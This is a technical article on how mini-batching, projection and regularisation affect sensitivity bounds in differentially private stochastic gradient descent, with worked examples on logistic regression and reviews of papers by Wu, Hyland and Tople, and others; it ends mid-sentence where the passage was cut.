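# How mini-batching and projection limit sensitivity in private stochastic gradient descent

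## Sensitivity, noise and gradient descent

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for databases of sensitive records, such as hospital admissions. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning, where the output is a trained model and the sensitive data are its training examples. The privacy risk is practical, as *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which researchers extracted exact copies of training data from language models in commercial use.

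Private training usually adds random noise, either during training or after it. The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that the result can change when one training record changes. Lower sensitivity allows less noise and therefore better accuracy. Mini-batching and projection are often used to limit sensitivity. Mini-batching averages the contributions of many records at each training step, which reduces the effect of each one. Projection moves the model's weights back into a ball of fixed radius whenever a step takes them outside it.

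### Neighbouring datasets

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in a single record, and there are two common definitions of this difference. Under replace-one, one record is swapped for any other possible record, so both datasets have n records. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, calls replace-one *bounded differential privacy* and add-or-remove *unbounded differential privacy*.

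Defining neighboring datasets by replacing an example, rather than by adding or removing one, roughly doubles the sensitivity. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *How to DP-fy ML* with a sum of numbers that each lie between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, whereas replacing a −1 with a +1 changes it by 2.

The choice between add-or-remove and replace-one also changes what the guarantee protects. Add-or-remove hides whether a person is in the data, while replace-one hides what their record contains, even from an attacker who already knows they took part. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, warn that most software libraries for private training compute the add-or-remove figure, which overstates the protection of a known participant's attributes. To test this, they fine-tuned the last layer of an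 image classifier 2,500 times. Half the runs included one planted gradient, and the other half included a gradient of the same length pointing the opposite way. An attacker who looked only at the resulting weights could tell the two groups apart better than the add-or-remove figure allows, but not better than the replace-one figure allows.

From here on, neighbouring datasets are two datasets of n records that differ in one replaced record, unless add-or-remove comes up by name.

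### The guarantee and the noise that buys it

Write S and S′ for two neighbouring datasets and A for a training algorithm that uses some randomness. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ.

With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no outcome is more than 1.65 times as likely with a given record as with its replacement, apart from the slack δ. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a worst case in which an algorithm exposes each record outright with probability δ, or δn records on average, so the standard advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. Analysts usually choose an ε under 1 for simple statistics, but in deep learning they tend to accept values up to 10.

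The same algorithm has larger privacy parameters under replace-one than under add-or-remove. An (ε, δ) guarantee for add-or-remove implies a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for replace-one. This general conversion is loose, so Pradhan and colleagues recommend computing the replace-one parameters directly where possible.

Post-processing, which is any further computation on a private output that does not use the data again, preserves the privacy guarantee. This property of the definition matters a great deal for projection.

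Sensitivity now has a precise meaning. For a computation f that returns a vector,

Δ = max ‖f(S) − f(S′)‖,

where the maximum runs over all neighbouring pairs and ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. It is a worst case over every dataset that could exist, so the dataset actually in hand may be far less sensitive than Δ suggests. The Gaussian mechanism makes f private by adding an independent normal random number to each coordinate of f(S), with standard deviation

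σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

This classical formula holds for ε below 1; sharper calibrations exist for larger values.

If we average 1,000 vectors, each of length at most 1, replacing one of them moves the average by at most 2/1,000, so Δ = 0.002. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the square root in the formula for σ is about 4.84, so σ is about 0.019. In 100 dimensions the noise vector has a typical length of 0.19, which is tolerable. In 10,000 dimensions its typical length is 1.9, which is longer than the average can be. Halving Δ halves the noise in any dimension, which is why people work so hard on sensitivity bounds.

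### Gradient descent with batches and a ball

Training searches for weights w that make a loss ℓ(w; z) small on the records z. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly steps the other way. With a batch Bₜ of b records and a step size η, one step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ; zᵢ), summed over the records i in Bₜ.

*Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2017) analyses a common version in which the program shuffles the data, divides them into n/b batches and goes through all the batches k times. This takes T = kn/b steps, and each record is used in k of them.

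If no record's gradient has norm greater than L, replacing one record in the batch changes the sum of gradients by at most 2L, since the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions. The average therefore changes by at most 2L/b, and the new weights by at most 2ηL/b. This bound shrinks as the batch size b grows, but it holds only if both versions of the step start from the same weights wₜ.

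Projection adds one operation at the end of the step:

wₜ₊₁ = Π(wₜ − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ; zᵢ)), where Π(v) = v · min(1, R/‖v‖).

Π leaves weights of length at most R as they are and shrinks longer ones to length R. Projection is non-expansive, meaning that it never moves two weight vectors further apart. Wu and colleagues use this to show that their sensitivity bounds hold unchanged for projected SGD.

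Projection does not lower the sensitivity bound, but it does limit the distance between any two models in the ball to the diameter, D = 2R. By itself, this limit is nearly useless as a sensitivity bound. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, it leads to noise of about 19R in every coordinate, while the whole weight vector has length at most R. Projection can therefore help only in combination with something else.

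### What the loss function has to offer

Logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label, shows what the remaining terms mean. Each record has a feature vector x, which preprocessing has scaled to length at most 1, and a label y that is +1 or −1. The loss is

ℓ(w; x, y) = ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)),

where ⟨w, x⟩ is the model's score for the record. The loss is near zero when the score has the right sign and is large, and it grows roughly in proportion to the score when the sign is wrong.

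The *gradient bound* L limits how much one record can change the weights. Here the gradient is −y·x multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so its length never exceeds that of x, and L = 1.

*Smoothness* limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move: ‖∇ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for any two weight vectors u and v. Wu and colleagues take β = 1 for the logistic loss. This is valid but larger than necessary. β = 1/4 would also work, because the second derivative of the logistic curve never exceeds 1/4. The sensitivity results for convex losses require step sizes of at most 2/β, so the smaller constant permits steps four times as long.

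A loss is *convex* if its graph never goes below any of its tangents, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. *Strong convexity* is stricter. It requires the graph at any point u to lie at least (λ/2)‖u − v‖² above the tangent at any point v, which means the curvature is at least λ everywhere. The logistic loss is convex but not strongly convex, because its curve flattens out for records that the model already classifies with confidence. The usual fix is to add a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², which statisticians add anyway to prevent overfitting. With the penalty, the loss is λ-strongly convex and its smoothness constant becomes 1 + λ.

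The gradient of the penalty is λw, which grows without limit as the weights grow, so the regularized loss no longer has a bounded gradient. Projecting the weights onto a ball of radius R restores the bound, with L = 1 + λR. For λ = 0.01 and R = 10, L is 1.1, compared with 1 for the plain logistic loss. Projection can therefore help a privacy proof by making L finite, even if it doesn't change the distance between two models.

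Neural network losses are not convex, and usually nobody can compute a useful L for them. Private training of networks therefore relies on clipping, which shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a chosen length C to that length.

### Noise once at the end, or noise at every step

*Output perturbation* means training as usual and adding noise once, to the finished weights. It requires no change to the training code, which is why Wu and colleagues called their version "bolt-on". But the noise must cover the sensitivity of the entire run. Once the replaced record appears in a batch, the weights of the two runs differ, so even the records that the two datasets share produce different gradients at every later step. Whether the gap between the weights then grows, stays the same or shrinks depends on the convexity and smoothness of the loss. Output perturbation therefore needs a proven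 bound on this gap, which according to Ponomareva and colleagues is feasible only for relatively simple models.

*Noisy SGD* adds Gaussian noise to the averaged gradient at every step, and its privacy analysis needs only the sensitivity of a single step, 2L/b. The analysis treats every noisy gradient as if the trainer had published it. Anyone could then compute the current weights from published information, so both runs may start the step from the same wₜ and differ only in the replaced record's gradient. Pillutla and colleagues state a theorem that, with Gaussian noise, the privacy guarantee is the same as if all the intermediate weights had been fixed in advance. They caution that this equivalence fails for some other kinds of noise. The argument doesn't use convexity, so with clipping it also covers neural networks.

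Privacy loss accumulates with every step that uses the record. The accounting also protects against an attacker who has seen every intermediate model, although the trainer usually releases only the last. Some of that protection may be unnecessary, so researchers study last-iterate privacy, the privacy loss when the intermediate models stay hidden, to find out whether a smaller bound holds.

The theory does not establish whether adding noise to the final model or during training gives the better model. Wu and colleagues got higher accuracy from output perturbation than from two earlier versions of noisy SGD. Six years later, Ponomareva and colleagues cited work in which well-tuned noisy gradient descent did better, even on small strongly convex problems.

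### Adding up the loss over many steps

Keeping count over thousands of steps is awkward with ε and δ. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed a measure that makes it easy. For an order α greater than 1, the Rényi divergence between the output distributions P and Q of an algorithm on two neighbouring datasets is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q,

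and the algorithm has Rényi privacy loss ρ at order α if this never exceeds ρ for any neighbouring pair. Losses at the same order simply add up over steps, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. For Gaussian noise the loss is

ρ = α · Δ² / (2σ²),

that is, the order times the squared sensitivity, divided by twice the variance. Mironov also proved that a loss of ρ at order α implies (ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-differential privacy, so one can do the sums in Rényi terms and convert at the end, choosing whichever α gives the smallest ε.

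For example, noisy SGD with n = 10,000 records, L = 1, batch size b = 100 and k = 10 passes takes 1,000 steps, but uses each record in only ten of them. Each step adds noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each coordinate of the averaged gradient. The sensitivity of a step is 2/100 = 0.02, so the Rényi privacy loss at order α is 0.02α each time a record is used and 0.2α in total. At δ = 0.00001, the best order is about 8.6, which gives ε of about 3.2.

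Doubling the batch to 200 with the same noise lowers the sensitivity to 0.01, the total privacy loss to 0.05α and ε to about 1.6. But ten passes then contain 500 steps instead of 1,000, so the model has half as many chances to improve. If the batches were secret random draws, each record would gain extra protection from the chance that it was not in the batch. This effect, called amplification by subsampling, is weaker for larger batches. Under this method of accounting, projecting the weights onto a ball after every step changes none of these figures, because it is post-processing of weights that are already noisy. The projection may still make the model more accurate by pulling back weights that the noise has moved far out.

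Mini-batching lowers the bound on one record's effect on a single step, and projection lowers the bound on the distance between two models or on the length of a gradient. For every kind of training that uses these methods, we need to ask whether the lower bounds make the released model more private or more accurate. This is easiest to check for logistic regression with noise added once, at the end, because one can follow the effect of a single record through the entire run.

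## Logistic regression with noise added once, at the end

The "bolt-on" algorithm of Wu and colleagues applies output perturbation to convex losses such as plain logistic regression, for which L = 1 and β = 1. It runs k passes of shuffled SGD with a constant step size η of at most 2/β, then adds noise scaled to the sensitivity, which is Δ = 2kLη, or Δ = 2kLη/b with batches of b records.

Adding Gaussian noise gives an (ε, δ) guarantee. For the stricter guarantee with δ = 0, Wu and colleagues draw a noise vector that points in a uniformly random direction and has average length dΔ/ε, where d is the number of weights. The length of Gaussian noise grows only with √d, so it is much smaller in high dimensions.

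The hard part is proving that this Δ is large enough. Earlier work on output perturbation usually bounded the sensitivity of the weights that exactly minimize the loss, which a few passes of SGD do not reach. Wu and colleagues bounded the sensitivity of the weights that SGD produces, wherever it stops.

### Why the gap grows by at most 2ηL per pass

The gap is the distance between the weight vectors of two SGD runs that start from the same weights and process neighbouring datasets S and S′ one record at a time. It starts at zero, and its largest possible value at the end of the runs is the sensitivity.

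SGD shuffles the records at random, so the two runs could visit them in different orders and use different records at almost every step. For that case, Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a bound of 2knLη, which is n times larger than 2kLη. Wu and colleagues avoid the larger bound by comparing only runs that visit the records in the same order. This is enough because the program picks the order without looking at the data, so each order has the same probability for S as for S′. Noise that is sufficient for every order is then also sufficient on average over all orders. The guarantee also holds if the order becomes public, whereas amplification by subsampling requires secret batches.

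Most steps now use a record that S and S′ share. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, show that such a step never widens the gap. They were studying why trained models do well on new data, but the same argument works for privacy. Let w and v be the current weights of the two runs, and let u = ∇ℓ(w; z) − ∇ℓ(v; z) be the difference between their gradients on the shared record z. The squared gap after the step is

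‖w − v − ηu‖² = ‖w − v‖² − 2η⟨u, w − v⟩ + η²‖u‖².

For a convex, β-smooth loss, ⟨u, w − v⟩ is at least ‖u‖²/β, and therefore

‖w − v − ηu‖² ≤ ‖w − v‖² − η(2/β − η)‖u‖².

The last term cannot increase the gap as long as η ≤ 2/β.

With a single weight, the slope of a convex loss never falls as the weight increases, so a gradient step pushes the larger of two values of the weight down relative to the smaller. The step multiplies their difference by 1 − ηc, where c is the average curvature between them. Since c lies between 0 and β, this factor stays between −1 and 1 if η ≤ 2/β, so the step doesn't increase the distance between the values. With a larger η, they could jump past each other and end up further apart.

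Once per pass, the runs reach the position where S and S′ differ. Each run then takes a step of length at most ηL, so the gap between them grows by at most 2ηL. After k passes, the gap is at most 2kηL.

Hardt and colleagues call this step-by-step accounting the *growth recursion* and use it to bound the average gap. If SGD draws a random record at each step, the replaced record comes up T/n times on average, and the average gap is at most 2LηT/n. But noise for privacy has to cover the worst case, and independent draws could pick the same record every time. Shuffling prevents this because each record appears exactly once per pass. The proof also works if the program reshuffles the data before each pass.

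### How tight the bound is

The bound cannot be smaller for convex losses in general. For example, suppose there is a single weight w, each record z is +1 or −1, and the loss is −Lzw. The gradient is −Lz at every w, so each record moves the weight by ηLz per pass. Replacing a +1 with a −1 therefore changes the final weight by exactly 2kLη over k passes.

That loss is a straight line, but a curved loss can have the same problem. In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) construct one that is convex and smooth, has bounded gradients, and makes the bound of Hardt and colleagues tight up to a constant factor. They also prove that for linear models the effect of a replaced record need not grow with the number of steps if the data satisfy a certain condition. But that result concerns an average over datasets, so it can't be used to set the noise for the worst dataset.

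For logistic regression, the gap seems to stay further below the bound. The gradient for a record has length p‖x‖, where p is the probability the model gives the wrong label. At w = 0 every record has p = 1/2, so the first use of the replaced record widens the gap by at most about ηL, half of what the bound allows. Later in training, p is small for records that the model classifies well. The gap can approach 2kLη only if both the original record and its replacement are badly misclassified on nearly every pass.

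The bound can be too small in practice because its proof assumes exact arithmetic. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, analyse training in which each update is rounded so that the weights remain multiples of a fixed spacing. Their counterexample for full-batch gradient descent again uses a straight-line loss, with records equal to 0 or 1. With n = 10,000, η = 0.01, L = 1 and a spacing of 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.0000153, seven records equal to 1 give an update of 0.000007, which rounds to zero, so the weight never moves. Eight such records give an update of 0.000008, which rounds up to 0.0000153. After 1,000 steps the weights for these two datasets differ by about 0.015, while the formula 2kLη/b with b = n and k = 1,000 gives a bound of only 0.002.

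For SGD that uses one record per step, Shin and Park find less damage. The worst-case effect of one record still grows in proportion to T/n with one weight, but in proportion to T²/n with two or more weights. They study generalization, not privacy, but the quantity they bound comes from the same gap. Ordinary floating-point numbers are usually spaced much more finely than those in this example, so the excess is probably small in practice. However, 2kLη alone does not give a strict guarantee.

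### What a larger batch buys

The batch version of the bound needs only one more step. An SGD update with a batch is the average of b updates that each use one record, all starting from the same weights. When the batch contains the replaced record, b − 1 of these updates leave the gap no wider than before, and the remaining one adds at most 2ηL. The average therefore adds at most 2ηL/b. Each record is still in one batch per pass, so the final bound is

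Δ = 2kLη/b.

With n = 10,000, k = 5, L = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for single records and 0.002 for batches of 50. This fifty-fold reduction depends on keeping the step size fixed. People who increase the batch size often increase the step size in the same proportion, because a pass with larger batches contains fewer steps. With batches of 50 and η = 0.5, the bound is 0.1 again.

Wu and colleagues do not compare the bound with the distance that training can cover, but the comparison follows directly from their result. A run takes T = kn/b steps of length at most ηL, so the longest path that the weights can travel is kηLn/b. Dividing the sensitivity bound by the length of this path gives

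(2kLη/b) / (kηLn/b) = 2/n.

The batch size, the step size, the number of passes and the gradient bound all cancel.

| Batch size | Step size | Steps | Longest path | Sensitivity bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 50,000 | 500 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.1 |

A larger batch with the same step size lowers the sensitivity bound only because it shortens the path the weights take during training. If training ends at distance r from the starting weights, that path was at least r long, so the sensitivity bound is at least 2r/n. With 10,000 records and r = 10, the bound is at least 0.002 for any choice of b, k and η.

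Shrinking the step size during training does not bring the ratio below 2/n either. The replaced record could be anywhere in the shuffled order, so the bound has to cover the position with the largest total step size. That total is at least the average over positions, which gives a ratio of exactly 2/n. Wu and colleagues analyse several schedules, including η = 2/(β(t + √n)) at step t. With n = 10,000, five passes and L = β = 1, their bound for this schedule is about 0.041, and the longest path is about 12.4. The ratio is about 0.0033, or 16 times 2/n, because a record in the first position gets a much larger step than the others.

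A larger batch helps when training on single records moves the weights along a much longer path than necessary. For example, Wu and colleagues' convergence theorem covers a single pass over the data with step size η = R/(L√n), with the weights held in a ball of radius R. The path can then be up to R√n long, which is 1,000 for R = 10 and n = 10,000, although the ball is only 20 wide. Much of this path is wasted because the gradients of single records point in different directions and partly cancel out. In a batch they cancel before the weights move, so a shorter path may be enough to reach equally good weights.

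The step size η can't keep increasing in proportion to b, because the proof requires η ≤ 2/β. Starting from η = 0.01 for single records, η reaches this limit at b = 200 if β = 1, or at b = 800 with the sharper value β = 1/4 for the logistic loss. Beyond the limit, the bound no longer holds. With b = 1,000 and η = 10, for example, a step on shared records could multiply a small gap near w = 0 by 1.5. If the trainer instead keeps η at its limit of 8, a path of 500 takes 63 full-batch steps. This requires 63 passes over the data rather than five, and the sensitivity bound is again about 0.1.

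### What Wu and colleagues found in their experiments

Wu and colleagues built their algorithm into Bismarck, a system that trains models inside a database. They compared it with noiseless SGD and with two noisy SGD algorithms, one by Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate from 2013 and one by Bassily, Smith and Thakurta from 2014. The 2013 algorithm supported only one pass over the data, and the 2014 algorithm needed on the order of n² steps, so for the comparison Wu and colleagues derived versions of both that make a few passes.

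The main tests used three datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, which the researchers reduced from 784 features to 50 by random projection. Protein has 72,876 training records with 74 features, and Forest Covertype has 498,010 with 54. Since MNIST has ten classes, the researchers trained ten yes-or-no models and gave each a tenth of the privacy budget. The main comparison used a batch size of 50.

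The bolt-on algorithm was more accurate than the 2013 and 2014 algorithms in every test, by up to a factor of four when public data were available for choosing the settings. When the researchers chose the settings privately, its accuracy was up to 3.5 times that of the 2014 algorithm and up to 3 times that of the 2013 one. The gain varied a lot. On Protein, the 2014 algorithm was almost as accurate as the bolt-on algorithm. On Forest Covertype, the bolt-on algorithm nearly matched training without noise at ε of about 0.05, while the 2014 algorithm did so only at about 0.4. In a further test on HIGGS, a dataset with 10.5 million training records, the bolt-on algorithm was almost as accurate as training without privacy, as expected if the noise shrinks in proportion to 2/n.

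Adding noise once is also simpler to implement, and it is faster with small batches. It took about ten lines of Python, while both competing methods required dozens of lines of C inside the training loop. With batches of 10, the competing methods took two to three times as long to run, and with single records, up to six times as long. At a batch size of 500, the difference almost disappeared.

The comparison favoured the bolt-on algorithm in some respects. Wu and colleagues point out that the 2014 algorithm has better theoretical guarantees than theirs if it can make n passes, far more than the five or ten in these tests. The 2014 algorithm also added up its privacy loss by a method older than Rényi accounting, and newer accounting would let it use less noise. This may partly explain why noisy gradient descent did better in the later work that Ponomareva and colleagues cite.

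Two experiments on MNIST varied the number of passes and the batch size, with δ = 0 and no weight penalty. With a batch size of 1 and ε = 4, accuracy fell from 0.71 after one pass to 0.45 after 20 passes. Increasing the batch size to 10 while keeping the 20 passes brought accuracy back up to 0.71.

All of these runs used a step size of 1/√n, or about 0.004, so we can work out the noise from the published settings. Each of the ten models had ε = 0.4.

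| Passes | Batch size | Sensitivity bound | Average noise length | Longest path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 1.0 | 245 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.163 | 20 | 4,899 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.016 | 2.0 | 490 | 0.71 |

The two runs with an accuracy of 0.71 have similar noise and similar paths, because 20 passes with batches of 10 are equivalent to two passes with single records in both respects. The larger batch therefore offset the harm from training for too long, and this evidence suggests that stopping early could have worked about as well. Wu and colleagues recommend batches of 50 to 200 and warn that larger ones may need more passes. When they added a penalty on large weights, which makes the noise independent of the number of passes, their accuracy approached that of training without noise as they increased the batch size from 50 to 200.

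### How far the weights really move

Hyland and Tople trained logistic regression models on pairs of neighbouring datasets, with the same random seed for both runs, and measured the distance between the final weights. They repeated this for many pairs and seeds, training at least about 20,000 models for each dataset. CIFAR2 contains images of planes and birds, and MNIST-binary contains images of the digits 3 and 5, both reduced to 50 features. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Forest is a two-class version of Forest Covertype. The batch size was 50 for Forest and 32 for the others.

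| Dataset | Training records | Passes | Published bound | Bound with whole passes | Largest measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR2 | 9,000 | 7.1 | 0.314 | 0.354 | 0.057 |
| MNIST-binary | 10,397 | 5.7 | 0.252 | 0.265 | 0.059 |
| Adult | 29,305 | 3.7 | 0.164 | 0.177 | 0.036 |
| Forest | 378,783 | 1.1 | 0.063 | 0.113 | 0.020 |

The published bounds equal 2TLη/n, with L = √2 because the models include a constant term. This is the same as 2kLη/b if k, the number of passes, can be a fraction. But each record is used a whole number of times. Training on Forest stopped after 1.1 passes, so a record may have been used twice, which raises the worst-case bound from 0.063 to 0.113. The column for whole passes applies this correction to all four datasets.

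The published bounds are 3.2 to 5.5 times the largest measured gaps, and the corrected bounds are 4.5 to 6.2 times those gaps. The bounds may be even looser than these ratios suggest, because Hyland and Tople built each dataset by overwriting one record with a fixed spare record. Two of their datasets therefore differ at two positions in the shuffled order, while the bound covers a difference at only one.

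They also tracked the gap during training. The bound increases with every pass, but the measured gap grew much more slowly, and on Forest it stayed roughly constant. This makes sense for a convex loss, because each run approaches the minimum for its own dataset, and once both are close, the gap depends mostly on the distance between the two minima.

A loose bound costs accuracy. At ε = 1, the logistic regression models lost the following:

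| Dataset | No noise | Noise for the published bound | Noise for the largest measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR2 | 0.788 | 0.719 | 0.763 |
| MNIST-binary | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.941 |
| Adult | 0.834 | 0.53 | 0.810 |
| Forest | 0.771 | 0.75 | 0.767 |

Noise reduces accuracy the most on the Adult dataset. The noise vector has a length of about 11 when scaled to the published bound, compared with 2.3 when scaled to the measured gap. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so an accuracy of 0.53 is worse than always guessing the lower income.

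Neural networks have no bound to compare with, because L is unknown and the loss is not convex. Hyland and Tople trained small networks with one hidden layer and between 511 and 817 weights, and measured largest gaps of 3.3 to 7.7, which are 84 to 165 times larger than for logistic regression on the same data. The gap kept growing during training. In a few cases, replacing one record moved the weights about as far as changing the random seed did. Hyland and Tople suspect that this happens when the replaced record comes up near the start of training.

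Hardt and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2015. They trained larger networks on images and text and found that the gap grew more slowly than the number of steps, while their theory allowed it to grow exponentially. When they put the replaced record at the start of training, the gap could grow much faster, especially for AlexNet, an image classifier.

### Why a measured maximum is not a guarantee

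Setting the noise from the measured gap would recover most of the lost accuracy, but it would not guarantee differential privacy. The guarantee must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, and Hyland and Tople tried only some of the pairs they could build from four datasets. Their replacement records were also ordinary, and a mislabelled or extreme record might move the weights further. The straight-line loss shows that the gap can reach the full 2kLη for some convex problems.

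Suppose someone sets the noise for Adult from the measured gap of 0.036, aiming for ε = 1, but some unusual record can move the weights by the full 0.177. The real ε for that record would be more than 4.

More experiments do not solve this. The largest value in a sample can only go up as the sample grows, and Hyland and Tople say they are probably underestimating the sensitivity slightly. A gap measured on private data is also private information. If one unusual record doubles the measured gap, the noise doubles as well, and the amount of noise in the released model may reveal that the record was there. Hyland and Tople avoid this leak by assuming that a similar public dataset is available for the measurement, but there is then no proof that the private data behave the same way.

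They also suggest adding less noise because SGD is itself random. Changing the random seed nearly always moved the weights further than replacing a record did, so they count this variation as part of the required noise. With the published bound, this recovered between 0.03% and 6.46% of the accuracy lost to privacy at ε = 1. The method assumes that the variation is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, and that the seed stays secret. They caution that their results are not a privacy guarantee, because these assumptions are too strong in practice.

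*Gradients Look Alike* (2023) studies typical records in noisy SGD with clipping (DP-SGD). It bounds the privacy loss of individual records over a full run and finds that the usual analysis often overestimates their sensitivity on common datasets, though that analysis is tight for some specially chosen datasets and models. Similarly, when noise is added once at the end of logistic regression, the worst case can occur, but ordinary records are often far from it.

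Other researchers change the noise rather than the sensitivity. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) replaces the Gaussian noise in output perturbation with noise from a different distribution, to get better accuracy for the same privacy. Its experiments cover logistic regression and support vector machines on six datasets. The method adds noise to the exact minimizer of a regularized loss, so it does not directly apply to SGD that stops early.

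Another option is to add the noise before training. In *objective perturbation*, the trainer adds a random linear term to the loss and then minimizes it as usual. The standard privacy proof requires the exact minimum, which is one reason Wu and colleagues preferred to analyse SGD itself. In *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, Watkins and Arora (2026) remove this requirement for full-batch gradient descent that stops after a finite number of steps. The correction for stopping early shrinks geometrically with the number of steps, and for models such as logistic regression the privacy bound does not depend explicitly on the number of weights. However, their proof needs a strongly convex loss, so it does not cover logistic regression without a penalty on the weights.

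## Regularised logistic regression with weights held in a ball

Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the logistic loss makes it λ-strongly convex. Each step on records shared by the two runs then multiplies the gap between their weights by at most some factor ρ below 1, whereas without the penalty the step may leave the gap unchanged. The differences caused by earlier uses of the replaced record shrink, so the sensitivity stops growing with the number of passes.

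For this case, Wu and colleagues have a second version of their bolt-on algorithm, which projects the weights onto a ball of radius R, decreases the step size as 1/(λt), and adds noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 2L/(λn), regardless of the number of passes. For batches of size b, they divide this sensitivity by b, as in the convex case. The single-record formula is valid, though twice as large as necessary for the radius they chose, but dividing it by b is a mistake. Both points take a few lines of algebra to show, with n = 10,000 records and λ = 0.01 as the running example.

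### What the ball does

As before, projection leaves the sensitivity bounds unchanged, keeps L finite at 1 + λR, and caps the distance between two runs' weights at 2R. Noise scaled to this cap is much larger than the weights. Projecting the noisy weights back onto the ball does not help, because it keeps their direction, which the noise almost entirely determines.

Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, prove that output perturbation with δ = 0 raises the average training loss by at most LΔd/ε, where d is the number of weights. With Δ = 2R, this bound is 2LRd/ε. A model with all weights at zero ignores the data, and its loss exceeds the minimum by at most LR. So the bound for noise scaled to 2R is lower than the bound for ignoring the data only if ε is above 2d, which is 100 for 50 weights.

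The cap of 2R is rarely the smallest bound available. The sensitivity of a fully trained model is at most 2/(λn), as shown below, so 2R is smaller only if R is below 1/(λn), which is 0.01 in the running example. With R that small, every predicted probability lies between 49.75% and 50.25%. The cap is more useful as a point of comparison for noisy SGD, because it doesn't grow with the number of steps. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD* (2024) plots it as a baseline for last-iterate privacy.

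### Why the penalty does not add to the sensitivity

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues set R = 1/λ, so L = 2. If training starts at zero, a ball of this size has no effect at all. One step of regularized SGD is

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ − ηgₜ,

where gₜ is the batch average of the logistic gradients and has length at most 1. If ‖wₜ‖ ≤ 1/λ, then

‖wₜ₊₁‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ.

The weights never leave the ball when the step size η is at most 1/λ, as it always is in this algorithm, so the projection never changes them.

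Yet the ball has doubled L in the formula, and with it the noise. To see why this is unnecessary, let w and v be the weights of the two runs just before they use z and its replacement z′. Suppose for a moment that both runs used z. The step would then shrink their gap by the factor ρ, like any shared step. Now switch the second run from z to z′. This moves its new weights by

η(∇ℓ(v; z) − ∇ℓ(v; z′)).

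Both gradients contain the same term λv, which cancels when they are subtracted, leaving the difference between two logistic gradients, each of length at most 1. The replaced record therefore adds at most 2η to the gap, rather than 2η(1 + λR), and the sensitivity bounds hold with L = 1 even if the weights are not held in a ball.

For logistic regression with R = 1/λ, the exact minimizer has sensitivity at most 2/(λn), but some papers give twice this bound. Lowy and Razaviyayn give 2(L + λR)/(λn), where L bounds the gradient of the loss before the penalty, and this equals 4/(λn) here. Watson, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2020), in *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also arrive at 4/(λn), although their L leaves the penalty out. The smaller bound follows from comparing the two datasets at w*, the minimizer for one of them. At w*, the gradient of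 the other dataset's regularised average loss has length at most 2/n, because only one record differs and the penalties cancel. Strong convexity then places the other minimizer within 2/(λn) of w*.

A trainer who wants to keep the projection can use a much smaller ball. The minimum of the regularized loss is no higher than its value at w = 0, which is ln 2. The penalty alone is therefore at most ln 2 there, so

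‖w*‖ ≤ √(2 ln 2/λ),

or 11.8 for λ = 0.01. A ball of radius 11.8 instead of 100 never excludes the best model, and L is 1.12 even with the penalty counted.

Only a very small ball noticeably lowers the sensitivity of the logistic part. Inside a ball of radius R, the number that multiplies x in the gradient is at most 1/(1 + e^(−R)), which is 0.993 for R = 5 and 0.73 for R = 1. This bound is also the highest probability that the model can give to any label, so setting R = 1 reduces the noise by 27% but prevents the model from giving any label a probability above 73%.

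### Larger batches with a constant step size

Chen, Lee and Kifer (2019), in *Rényi Differentially Private ERM for Smooth Objectives*, work out how batches affect the gap when the step size stays constant. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, means minimizing the average loss over the training records.) A step on a shared batch multiplies the gap by at most

ρ = max(|1 − ηλ|, |1 − ηβ|).

A step on the batch with the replaced record does the same and then adds at most 2ηL/b. The worst place for that record is the last batch of the pass, where nothing follows to shrink its latest contribution. A pass has n/b steps, so a contribution from one pass earlier has shrunk by ρ^(n/b), one from two passes earlier by ρ^(2n/b), and so on. The sum of this series is at most

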